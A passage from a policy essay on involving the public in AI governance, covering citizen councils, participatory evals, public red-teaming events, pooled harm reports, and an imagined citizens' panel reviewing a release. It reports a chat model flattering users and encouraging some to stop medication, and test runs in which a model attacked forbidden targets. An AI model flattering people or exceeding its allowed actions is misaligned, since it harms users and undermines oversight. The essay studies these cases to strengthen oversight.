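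The proposal depends on the government's power as a customer. Developers would have no legal duty to comply, but Frazier expects few to give up federal business, and he thinks large firms and non-profit organisations would come to prefer the same standard. The council needs this incentive because randomly selected citizens, unlike the AIDS activists, have nothing to withhold.

Frazier accepts that a developer could still train one model for the government and sell a different one to everybody else. The council would also depend heavily on CAISI. The centre would help to compile the briefing, vet the candidates and decide when to call the members back, so an administration that controlled CAISI could influence the council without changing its members. Developers are likely to be the best-prepared contributors to the pool, so members might end up choosing among three documents that developers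 had written.

McMullan and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of these documents also faces a legal obstacle in the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to tell a company what to publish, which helps explain the appeal of using contracts. But US courts also limit the conditions that the government can attach to its money.

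A month later, Frazier and Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher, proposed a different scheme in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (2026). Panels of citizens chosen by lot would consider hypothetical cases, such as whether to declare war or how to resolve a legal dispute. Models would work through the same cases, and those whose conclusions and reasoning came closest to the panels' would have an advantage in winning government contracts.

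Frazier and Reddie acknowledge problems with the comparison. Developers would train their models to do well on it, and a model could lose marks for reasoning better than the public. The public has no single view on abortion or gun control for a model to match, so Frazier and Reddie suggest testing whether a model can represent each side fairly. On a technical subject such as bank regulation, the panel would probably follow whichever expert explained it most persuasively. The constitution council would have a similar problem, because its members would learn about AI from material that government and industry experts had compiled.

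They also point out that nobody can pack a panel chosen by lottery. The commission that ran the panels would be easier to capture, because politicians would appoint its members. They would therefore limit each party to a bare majority of the seats and give members staggered six-year terms, as Congress did for the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Frazier's original council would need similar protection for CAISI.

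### Rules of behaviour and release decisions

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked participants in any of its consultations whether it should release a model. OpenAI covers the rules for models and release decisions in separate documents. Public input went into the Model Spec, but the release decision on GPT-6 Astra depended mainly on OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The EU's code comes closer, because it requires developers of the most capable models to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and to assess their models against it. People who commented on the drafts could therefore influence how a developer prepares for a release, but they had no say in the level each company chose or in whether a particular model met it. Frazier's council would have no say in these decisions either, since any model trained on an approved constitution would qualify, even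 if it was very good at breaking into computers.

Good rules of behaviour can reduce the harm a model does, and some directly address dangerous uses. But a rule against helping with cyberattacks doesn't settle how often a model may break it before the developer should withhold the model. People would need to see test results to decide that, which brings back the problems of timing and secrecy that consultations on rules avoid. Projects that ask the public to rank risks for testing, or to debate the pace of development, face more of these problems.

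## Involving affected people in testing a model, before and after release

The tests in a system card can only find problems that someone chose to look for. Evaluations of general capability are widespread, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found gaps in how developers and outsiders test for effects on society. Someone affected by AI, such as a junior analyst who fears for her job, might have noticed one of these gaps if asked.

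Affected people can add evidence when testers choose which harms to look for, write test cases, judge the model's answers, attack the model, or collect reports of harm after release. People who take part early can change what a developer looks for, but they have to guess how others will use the model. After release, people know how the model affected them, but some of the harm has already happened.

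### Choosing which harms to test for

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which also worked on Anthropic's public constitution, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online tool to choose between two statements at a time about what AI safety should ensure, and they could add their own. The tool scored each of the 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, by its wins and losses.

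Participants wrote all of the top five statements. The winner, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The other four called for regulation, controls on harmful answers, AI that helps people, and developers who are open about their work. The success of participants' statements is a good reason to let people add to a list instead of only ranking it. However, statements added late had probably been in fewer contests, which makes extreme scores more likely.

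The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every category of specific harm, and misuse ranked highest among the harms. The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk. The ranking only weakly supports this, because few people would vote against oversight in general, while a statement about a particular danger is easier to doubt.

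It is also hard to design a test around a wish for AI to help people. Overreliance was a more useful concern because researchers can measure it. The Collective Intelligence Project suggested comparing how often people believe a false claim from a model with how often they believe the same claim from a person.

Moderators removed statements that the organisers could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. That made sense for a project about designing tests, but readers can't tell from the ranking how many participants would have preferred no such models. The heart-failure survey, by contrast, let patients choose "no device".

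OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a discussion with participants and respond to the results. Six participants came, all volunteers. One said she used ChatGPT daily and could see herself becoming dependent on it, much as people who use GPS stop learning their way around. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but mostly pointed to work already under way and didn't promise a particular test.

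The Collective Intelligence Project has since made its surveys regular and international. Its *Global Dialogues* recruit people online for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, in which they answer questions and respond to each other's views. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 55 per cent thought AI would make good jobs harder to find. About one in seven knew someone whose use of AI had distorted their sense of reality.

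Testers can use the last figure to decide where to look, but not to estimate how common the problem is, since several participants may know of the same case and none had to show that AI caused it. The sample may also be unusual. Three quarters of the employees in it said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, which seems high for the world's workforce.

The published accounts don't quite agree either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of the year, counts more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues, while the index counts more than 6,000 in seven. In the review, 58 per cent of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. In the index, 58 per cent is the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, which is a different claim. A developer basing a test on this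 figure would need the wording of the original question.

### Writing test cases and judging the answers

Once testers have chosen a harm to test for, they need realistic examples of it. Lalani (2026), in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, imagines a woman in India who asks a chatbot for help in a mixture of Hindi and English. Her husband sometimes hits her, and she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A tester elsewhere might have written the question in standard English and given full marks for advice to call the police, which wouldn't help this woman because she has already ruled that out.

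The Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, a platform where people who can't program can build tests for AI models. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the organisation worked with civil society groups there to test models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question supplied the local context. The organisation also worked with mental health professionals and The Human Line Project on a test covering psychosis, suicide and child safety.

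Tests that use short questions miss some of these harms. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* points out that most tests use problems without context, whereas people may talk to a model for hours as if it were a therapist. Someone who has had such conversations can describe how the exchanges changed over time, and a tester can then write a test as long as those conversations.

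Affected people can also judge models' answers. Samiksha, a project in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, which has a nationwide workforce, has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgements of answers. Workers are paid for each task, and experts oversee the project. Workers and experts know different things. For example, a farmer can tell whether she could follow a model's advice with the tools and money she has, but she may not know whether the pesticide dose it recommends is safe.

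People judging a model's answers may disagree about values even when they agree on the facts. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce a test of political bias, with 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. The organisers report more than 70 per cent agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. In October 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project published a test on free expression, built with 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

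It is harder to find out what developers did with the results. The Collective Intelligence Project claims its evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release plans in 2025, but its review names no model that changed. The organisation also lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders, so it has reason to describe these relationships favourably. A developer could confirm the claim by stating in a system card which tests it ran and what it did about the failures.

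Simulated users are cheaper than real ones. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, on subjects from physical health to discrimination. Researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out, which would be impractical with thousands of volunteers. But a simulated user's behavior is generated by a model, so it is unlikely to ask a question like the Indian woman's if that model's training data contained nothing similar.

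### Attacking the model in public

Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or do harm. Professionals usually do this work, but in August 2023 visitors to DEF CON, a large annual computer security conference, could attack models from several leading developers at an event the White House had announced that May. Adversarial Nibbler, a project that began in July 2023, invited the public to find prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In February 2024, participants at an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, attacked models and discussed how the models might be useful in Black people's lives.

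Organisers expected different things from these events. Developers wanted examples of failures that they could fix, especially ones their own staff would not recognise. Community organisers hoped that participants would learn how models go wrong and discuss what they wanted from AI. Some organisers thought the public did not want to know the details of AI design and mainly wanted protection.

Finding a model's failures can conflict with teaching beginners and hearing from affected people. A competition that awards points for each failure produces many examples, but skilled attackers dominate it and beginners may learn little. One participant at Greenwood felt the event was far too advanced for the people in the room. An organiser who wants useful attacks might recruit experienced people, but hearing from a neighbourhood has to begin with explaining what a model is.

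Participants could easily find failures that show up in a single exchange, such as a false statement about an election or a stereotyped picture. Their backgrounds helped, since someone who has heard a coded insult all her life will recognise it in a model's answer. They could not easily find harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. They also could not tell how often ordinary users would encounter a failure, because they were trying to cause failures.

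Developers could use the findings most directly, by adding successful attacks to their tests or training models to resist them, while participants often had no way to learn what had changed. Users who press a chatbot's thumbs-down button also can't see whether it affects later training. One student worried that companies gained a reputation for listening while they collected data worth more to them than the feedback. NICE's feedback letters, which tell patient groups what their evidence achieved, would be a useful example to follow.

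If people attack a company's models outside an organised event, the company may suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. US law has offered no specific protection for testing generative AI in good faith. Publishing a flaw immediately can also help criminals, so security researchers often tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. An AI developer could promise not to sue people who follow the same procedure.

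### Pooling reports after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It encouraged some people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The company's own tests had not shown how serious the problem was, which became clear only after thousands of ordinary conversations.

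Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that OpenAI's users were partly lucky that complaints about ChatGPT's flattery spread quickly on social media, because the flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable public action by OpenAI. Dai and colleagues accept that delusions are harder to fix than a bad update, but suspect that separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than a visible pattern does.

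Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report specific bad experiences. An administrator pools the reports over time to look for patterns. If a pattern reaches a level set in advance, the administrator acts, for example by investigating, warning users or going back to an earlier model. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they can't show how one system affects its users. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

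They borrow much of the idea from medicine. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination from patients, doctors and manufacturers. A single report proves little, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Health agencies therefore look for problems that are reported unusually often and then investigate whether the vaccine is responsible.

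Collecting complaints does not ensure that anyone acts on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must reply. This may help the person who complained. Academic researchers have also found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law that had resulted from analysing them together.

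Who runs a reporting system affects what happens to the reports. A developer knows the most about its users and can change the model immediately, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A customer such as a hospital can collect its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool, warn staff about common errors and press the supplier to correct them. An outside group is more independent but may lack data and money. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's recommendations often led people to videos they regretted watching, especially in languages other than English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study had changed its algorithm. Ride-hailing drivers had more success with FairFare, a tool that pools data on their pay. It helped them organise and contributed to new legislation.

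### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 200,000 people use a chatbot for health advice, and 20,000 of them write in Spanish. Over several months, 400 users report dangerous advice, including 80 who write in Spanish.

| | Spanish-speaking users | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports of dangerous advice | 80 | 400 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 4 | 2 |

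Spanish speakers make up 10 per cent of users but sent 80 of the 400 reports of dangerous advice, or 20 per cent, which is twice the average rate. If they reported at the same rate as other users, they would have sent about 40, and chance would seldom have pushed the number above 52, so 80 is far too many to be explained by chance.

A high rate of reports may still have an innocent explanation, because some groups complain more readily than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to allow for this:

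Relative rate of harm = (group's share of reports ÷ group's share of users) ÷ relative tendency to report

A group's tendency to report is its number of reports per actual case of harm, compared with the average. Suppose Spanish speakers report harm at twice the average rate. If their tendency to report is 25 per cent above average, their rate of harm is 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If the reporting form is only in English and they report half as readily as the average user, it is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 times the average. An administrator can't learn this tendency from the reports alone and has to estimate it another way, perhaps by contacting a random sample of users.

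An administrator who checks the numbers after every report, or checks many groups, will eventually see a false alarm by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore require stronger evidence for an alarm than a single check would need. They tried their method on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, and could have identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. That would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021, well before studies confirmed which group was most at risk.

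The researchers had the advantage of already knowing that myocarditis was the problem. They also had government figures on how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine. The method doesn't work without such figures. Suppose an outside group runs the chatbot scheme and doesn't know how many users write in Spanish. If the true share is 25 per cent instead of 10, Spanish speakers should have sent 100 of the 400 reports. Their 80 reports would then suggest that they were safer than average rather than at greater risk.

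Developers could solve part of this problem by publishing how many people use a model in each language, country and age group. But they usually don't know which users have had a psychotic episode, and asking everyone would be intrusive. For people affected by someone else's use of a model, such as the Australian Medicare patients, there may be no list of users to count. Small groups are also at a disadvantage, because if a model harms two groups at the same raised rate, the method will usually detect the harm to the larger group first.

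People may also send false reports to damage a company, or may not know that they can report problems. Drug safety systems face these difficulties too, but a drug usually stays the same for years while reports accumulate. A developer may have replaced its model by the time a pattern appears, so each report should record which version the person used.

### A preference study on releasing a model

In medicine, preference studies measure how much risk people would accept for a treatment's benefits. Reports of harm don't show this for AI models, and most surveys about AI measure opinions instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes polls from 30 countries on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Someone who thinks they do might still want a developer to delay a model for six months.

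Two surveys from the Collective Intelligence Project come closer. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, people were more willing to accept AI agents if humans could step in and correct mistakes. *Built on Shared Knowledge* (2026) covers trade-offs in sharing the wealth AI creates. Both could help researchers choose questions for a study on release, but neither measures what people would give up to get one release plan rather than another.

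A discrete-choice experiment could do so by asking people to choose repeatedly between plans. For a model with strong hacking skills, the plans might differ in the ways below, where the levels are invented.

| Feature of the plan | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Delay before general release | None, 3 months, 12 months |
| Who has access during the delay | Nobody, vetted security staff, all paying customers |
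| Legitimate security requests the model refuses | 5%, 20%, 40% |
| Yearly chance that misuse shuts down local hospitals' computers for a week | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 |

People could also choose not to release the model. An analyst could use their choices to estimate how long a delay they would accept to lower the risk of a shutdown.

Much of the method would carry over from health. Researchers could interview hospital staff and security workers before choosing the features, test whether respondents understood the numbers, and look for groups with different priorities. A security researcher who wants fewer refusals and a small hospital that needs time to install updates would probably choose different plans.

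The comparison with health fails in the last row of the table. A developer can set the delay and the conditions of access, and it can measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests, but nobody knows the yearly chance of a shutdown. A drug trial counts side effects in people who took the drug, though even the Maestro trial was too small to measure a rare risk of death. The UK institute could count how often Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations, but a hospital manager can't work out from that count how likely an attack on her hospital is. The likelihood depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards stop them, how well the hospital protects itself, and whether the attackers could have used another model.

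One way round this is to ask the public only for the highest risk it would accept and leave experts to estimate the actual risk. Suppose people would accept a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000. If every credible estimate is below that, the survey supports release. If the estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the survey can't settle whether to release, because the experts disagree by more than any difference the survey could measure.

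Researchers could also vary how uncertain the risk is from plan to plan. Respondents might choose between a slower plan, where experts agree on the risk, and a quicker one, where experts disagree. The answers would show how long respondents would wait for better evidence, and a developer could use that information without knowing the true risk.

The two cases would differ even if the estimate were perfect. A patient who accepts a risk of infection accepts it mostly for herself, while someone answering a survey about an AI model accepts risks for strangers, some of them in other countries. The risks also differ in whether people are harmed separately or all at once. If 10,000 patients each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from an implant, about one will die. A national shutdown with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year will almost certainly harm nobody, but if it happens, it will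 harm a great many people at once. Respondents might reasonably treat these risks differently even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

### Where lived experience counts as evidence

Lived experience is strongest as evidence of harms that have already happened. Someone who came to believe a chatbot's delusional claims can describe how the conversation drew her in, and her family may have noticed changes that she didn't. These accounts are especially important because a person who is still deluded is unlikely to report a problem. Employees know which mistakes an AI tool makes in their work and who has to correct them.

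Discrimination is less straightforward because a rejected applicant knows how a company treated her, but not whether it would have treated someone else better. She needs other people's reports to find out. Personal accounts of mental health harm or lost work also leave the cause uncertain, as parents' accounts did in the eteplirsen case. An illness might have developed without the chatbot, and an employer might have cut the job anyway.

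Affected people have much less relevant experience with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Someone who has survived an epidemic doesn't know from that experience whether a model could help a criminal grow a virus. Testers need specialist knowledge to answer that question, and they have to keep some of their methods secret. Waiting for reports after release would be reckless if the first report could be of an outbreak.

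A good objection to dividing harms this way is that it leaves the gravest risks to experts, who have never lived through an AI-assisted epidemic either and must also rely on judgement. People who have been through similar disasters know things the experts may not. A nurse whose hospital lost its computers in a criminal cyberattack could explain which patients were in danger first and how long the staff managed on paper. Her account could change which attacks a developer simulates and how severe it considers them.

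The nurse's experience is evidence about the consequences of an attack, as the objection says, but it doesn't show whether a particular model could carry one out. It is therefore better to give affected people and specialists different questions about the same harm than to give them different harms. Affected people can give evidence on what a harm does to those who suffer it, including harm from a cyberattack, while specialists test whether the model can cause it. How much of that risk other people should have to bear is a third question, which neither group can settle from what it knows.

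## Giving the public a part in the release decision itself

A developer's leaders still decide how much danger everyone else will live with, even when testers can estimate how often a safeguard fails and a nurse can describe what happens when a hospital loses its computers. Proposals to give the public a part in that decision range from an online form to an assembly of people from around the world. Most resemble something a health agency already does.

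### Five designs

The simplest proposal is a public comment period on a draft safety case, which the developer would publish before deciding whether to release the system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other designs require more from participants.

| Design | Who takes part | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
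| Comment period | Anyone | The draft safety case | Write in before the decision |
| Public hearing | Anyone who asks to speak | The draft, and the developer's answers to questions | Speak, and hear experts question the developer |
| Lay members on a review board | Two or three people | Confidential test results | Question staff and vote on the board's recommendation |
| Standing citizens' panel | About 100 people chosen by lot | A public summary that a few members check against the confidential results | Recommend release, delay or conditions |
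| Global assembly | People chosen by lot from many countries | Evidence on the whole field | Recommend how fast development should go |

A comment period costs little and lets people in other countries take part. But commenters are self-selected, and a large software company can write more and longer comments than a small hospital.

A hearing makes an awkward question harder to ignore, because the developer has to answer it in front of journalists and independent experts. But it might attract an unrepresentative crowd, as FDA hearings do. Security firms that wanted Astra would have had good reason to attend a hearing on it, while the future victims of a cyberattack would not have attended.

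A lay member of a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could read the confidential report on a model's safeguards and object before the release decision. But the company would choose her, could outvote her and would probably bind her to secrecy, so the public might never learn that she had objected. She would be more useful on a board that the company didn't control.

A lottery would choose the members of a standing panel, which would be large enough to include people who never use AI. The panel would be much like Frazier's proposed constitution council, but it would consider whether to release a model instead of which principles to train it on.

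### An assembly on the pace of development

A panel that reviews one model at a time never gets to ask whether developers should be moving so fast. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to consider that question. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

They published the essay on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours, and Elon Musk said he agreed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

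Landemore and Tang argue that the race would continue even if the chief executives all agreed, because the companies are racing inside a larger contest between the United States and China. Neither government wants to slow down first and give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use China as their main argument against binding rules at home. If the global race ended, they would lose their best excuse for continuing the domestic one.

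Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay. In AI, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

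Some invented numbers show why trust matters so much in this game. They give the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing down is better if p is more than two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will slow down will race, and one that is 70 per cent confident will slow down, even if both governments want the same things.

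Landemore and Tang see assurance, rather than coercion by a world power, as the way out. They say it requires verification and a witness whom all parties find credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could help with verification, since they would see inside the companies. But the companies would engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their word would not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. The US and Chinese governments can't be the witness either, because they are in the race themselves. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

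The argument depends on the number in the bottom left of the table. If a government values a lead over a rival that has slowed down at 5 instead of 3, racing is always the better choice and no witness can help. *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a commentary in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, describes the race this way, as a prisoner's dilemma. It reports that President Trump refused to slow down because China would take the lead, and that China dismissed the idea as a delaying tactic by American companies. These statements don't settle which game it is, because a government that would slow down if it trusted its rival also has good reason to sound this stubborn in public.

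An assembly would also have to rely on others to check whether anyone was keeping to the pace of development it judged acceptable, because its members can't inspect data centres. To be credible in both Beijing and Washington, it would need Chinese and American members who could speak freely, which organisers might struggle to guarantee.

There is also no single pace to set for all AI systems. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compared AI tools to transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation is known to be safe and should keep speeding up, while the computing power meant for systems beyond anyone's understanding should go to safer uses. An assembly would have to decide which systems belong in each category, and would need a good deal of technical advice to do so.

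In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for choosing citizens by lot. In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a three-tier plan in case there was too little time for a full citizens' assembly.

- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and models would draft a statement from the answers within months.
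- People from many countries would discuss and revise the draft online, with AI facilitators.
- National and local assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the text.

Some evidence suggests that the early tiers are practical. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week, and in 2022 Meta held small-group discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society on earth. A draft by such models could present one narrow outlook as the world's. A consultation through chatbots would also miss people who don't use them.

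The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which campaigners and governments cite against violators. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that companies don't end up owning a process they started.

A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation included in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was first held in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, explains that the dialogue should turn the findings of a 40-member scientific panel into direction for policymakers. She expected governments, scientists and civil society organisations to attend.

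About thirty organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes the assembly as a new institution that would begin with climate change. Citizens' Track launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting and published recommendations for the next dialogue on 31 July. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The campaign could plausibly influence what governments say about AI. But the UN dialogue doesn't license models, so a place in it would give citizens no direct say in a release.

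### Accepted risk and imposed risk

Patients' claim to a say in drug reviews rests partly on individual choice. Someone who takes vedolizumab for ulcerative colitis both runs the risk of side effects and hopes to benefit from the drug. When a regulator approves it, she gains a treatment option that she can still refuse.

Not everyone exposed to the risks of an AI release can choose whether to accept them. A programmer who uses Astra may accept the risk that it will mishandle her code, but a bank customer who loses his savings in an attack had no such choice. He may gain nothing from the model, and he can't avoid the risk by not using it. A citizens' panel can't accept the risk for him either. If all 100 members voted for release, that might be a good collective decision, but he still wouldn't have consented.

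The argument from individual choice therefore supports public participation in AI much less strongly than it supports patient participation. It gives no more support to the idea that people accept AI's risks by using it. An employee whose manager requires her to use a chatbot has hardly chosen it, and even an enthusiastic user hasn't agreed to a higher chance of a power cut.

The argument from fairness, however, becomes stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth £20 a year to each of its 50 million users, or £1 billion in total, but creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would cost each of the country's 60 million people £5,000. The expected cost is £300 million, or £5 a person, so the release looks worthwhile, with an expected net benefit of £700 million. Each user is £15 better off on average, but the other 10 million people get no benefit and each bear an expected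 loss of £5. A survey of users could find unanimous support for the release, but it would leave out the views of those 10 million people.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also ride in cars or buy goods that arrive by road. On this view, the non-users could fairly bear their £5 if they gained from AI in other ways, perhaps because the model's users fixed flaws in hospital software. Someone has to check that they do gain, and it shouldn't be only the company that profits from the release.

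People also seem to tolerate less risk when someone else imposes it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Later researchers disputed the figure and found that dread and the scale of a disaster also affect how much risk people accept. Even so, a developer would be unwise to set the acceptable risk of a release at the level patients accept for a treatment.

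Medicine also imposes risks on people who didn't choose them. NHS patients who lose care because the money went to an expensive drug are a closer parallel to the bank customer than the patient who takes the drug. Delaying a release can also put people at risk, if they depend on systems that a better model would have helped repair. So fairness doesn't create a presumption against release, but it does affect who should take part in the decision. A panel needs members who don't use the model, and a purely national panel would still leave out people abroad, such as Australia's Medicare patients.

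### A panel fitted into 27 days

OpenAI warned the public about Astra on 7 August 2026 and began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days later. A standing panel could have met in that time if its members had been ready.

In this imagined scheme, the panel has 100 members who serve for two years after a three-month briefing, as on Frazier's council. The organisers choose them much as Taiwan chose an assembly on fraudulent online advertising in 2024. As Tang describes it, the organisers in Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose a group of 447 people that matched the population. They sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter persuaded the other nine. At the same ratio, choosing a panel of 100 would require about 45,000 messages, and probably more, since fewer people would agree to serve for two years.

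The panel does its slowest work in the spring, before any model arrives, when its members debate how much risk is acceptable and publish some limits. One limit is that a developer should not put a model on general release if it attacks forbidden targets in more than 5 per cent of simulated runs, or in more than 1 per cent of runs where its instructions rule out internet access. A developer that wants to exceed a limit has to justify it to the panel.

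| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | OpenAI notifies the panel and publishes its draft release plan; public comments open |
| 8–20 August | 1–13 | Outside testers work; members spend five hours reading |
| 21 August | 14 | Testers deliver a public summary and a confidential annex; comments close |
| 22–23 August | 15–16 | The panel questions OpenAI, the testers, critics, security researchers and hospital managers |
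| 24–28 August | 17–21 | OpenAI and the testers answer further questions in writing |
| 29 August | 22 | Members deliberate at tables of ten, then vote |
| 31 August | 24 | The panel publishes its recommendation, reasons and any dissent |
| 2 September | 26 | OpenAI publishes its decision and replies to each reason |
| 3 September | 27 | The rollout begins, if OpenAI still intends it |

The panel could have discussed two results from the UK AI Security Institute. In the runs that did not mention internet access, Astra's attack rate was 12 per cent (60 of 499). The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 15 per cent, clearly above the 5 per cent limit. In the runs that ruled out access, the rate was 0.4 per cent (2 of 500). This is within the 1 per cent limit, but the interval extends to about 1.4 per cent, so 500 runs are too few to be sure that the true rate is within the limit. Panel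 members would also need to know whether the tests used the same safeguards as the planned release.

The members could then choose between general release, access for vetted defenders only, and a delay. A recommendation would need 60 votes, to guard against a majority that arises by chance. If informed members of the public would split evenly on a delay, a random group of 100 would produce 60 or more votes for it less than 3 per cent of the time. The real protection would be weaker, because people who agree to serve aren't a perfectly random sample and members influence one another.

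The panel could judge whether a 12 per cent attack rate in simulations was tolerable given the model's benefits, who should get access first, and how long a delay was justified. It could also consider whether OpenAI was right to accept a model that was harder to monitor. It could not judge whether Astra would behave in reality as it did in simulations, why it attacked those targets, or how likely a national emergency was.

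*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar division. It argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. It would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, who can work quickly and handle dangerous information.

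Each member would work 26 hours, counting three seven-hour days of meetings and the reading. At $40 an hour, the fees would come to $104,000, not counting staff and travel. The members' time is a tighter constraint than the money. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the panel would hold about five reviews a year for one company, which would take each member 130 hours. Reviews for four such companies would take 520 hours, which few people with jobs could manage. The panel would have to meet only for models that exceeded a published limit or raised a new kind of danger.

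The test results and the dates of OpenAI's announcements are real, but the limits, the voting rule, the fee and the timetable are invented. The scheme also assumes that testers could produce useful results in two weeks, though Apollo Research's three-day tests were inconclusive. Finally, it assumes that OpenAI would have cooperated and said when it would decide, since nobody outside the company knew in August that 27 days were available. A real scheme would therefore need a minimum notice period.

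### Time, secrecy and expertise

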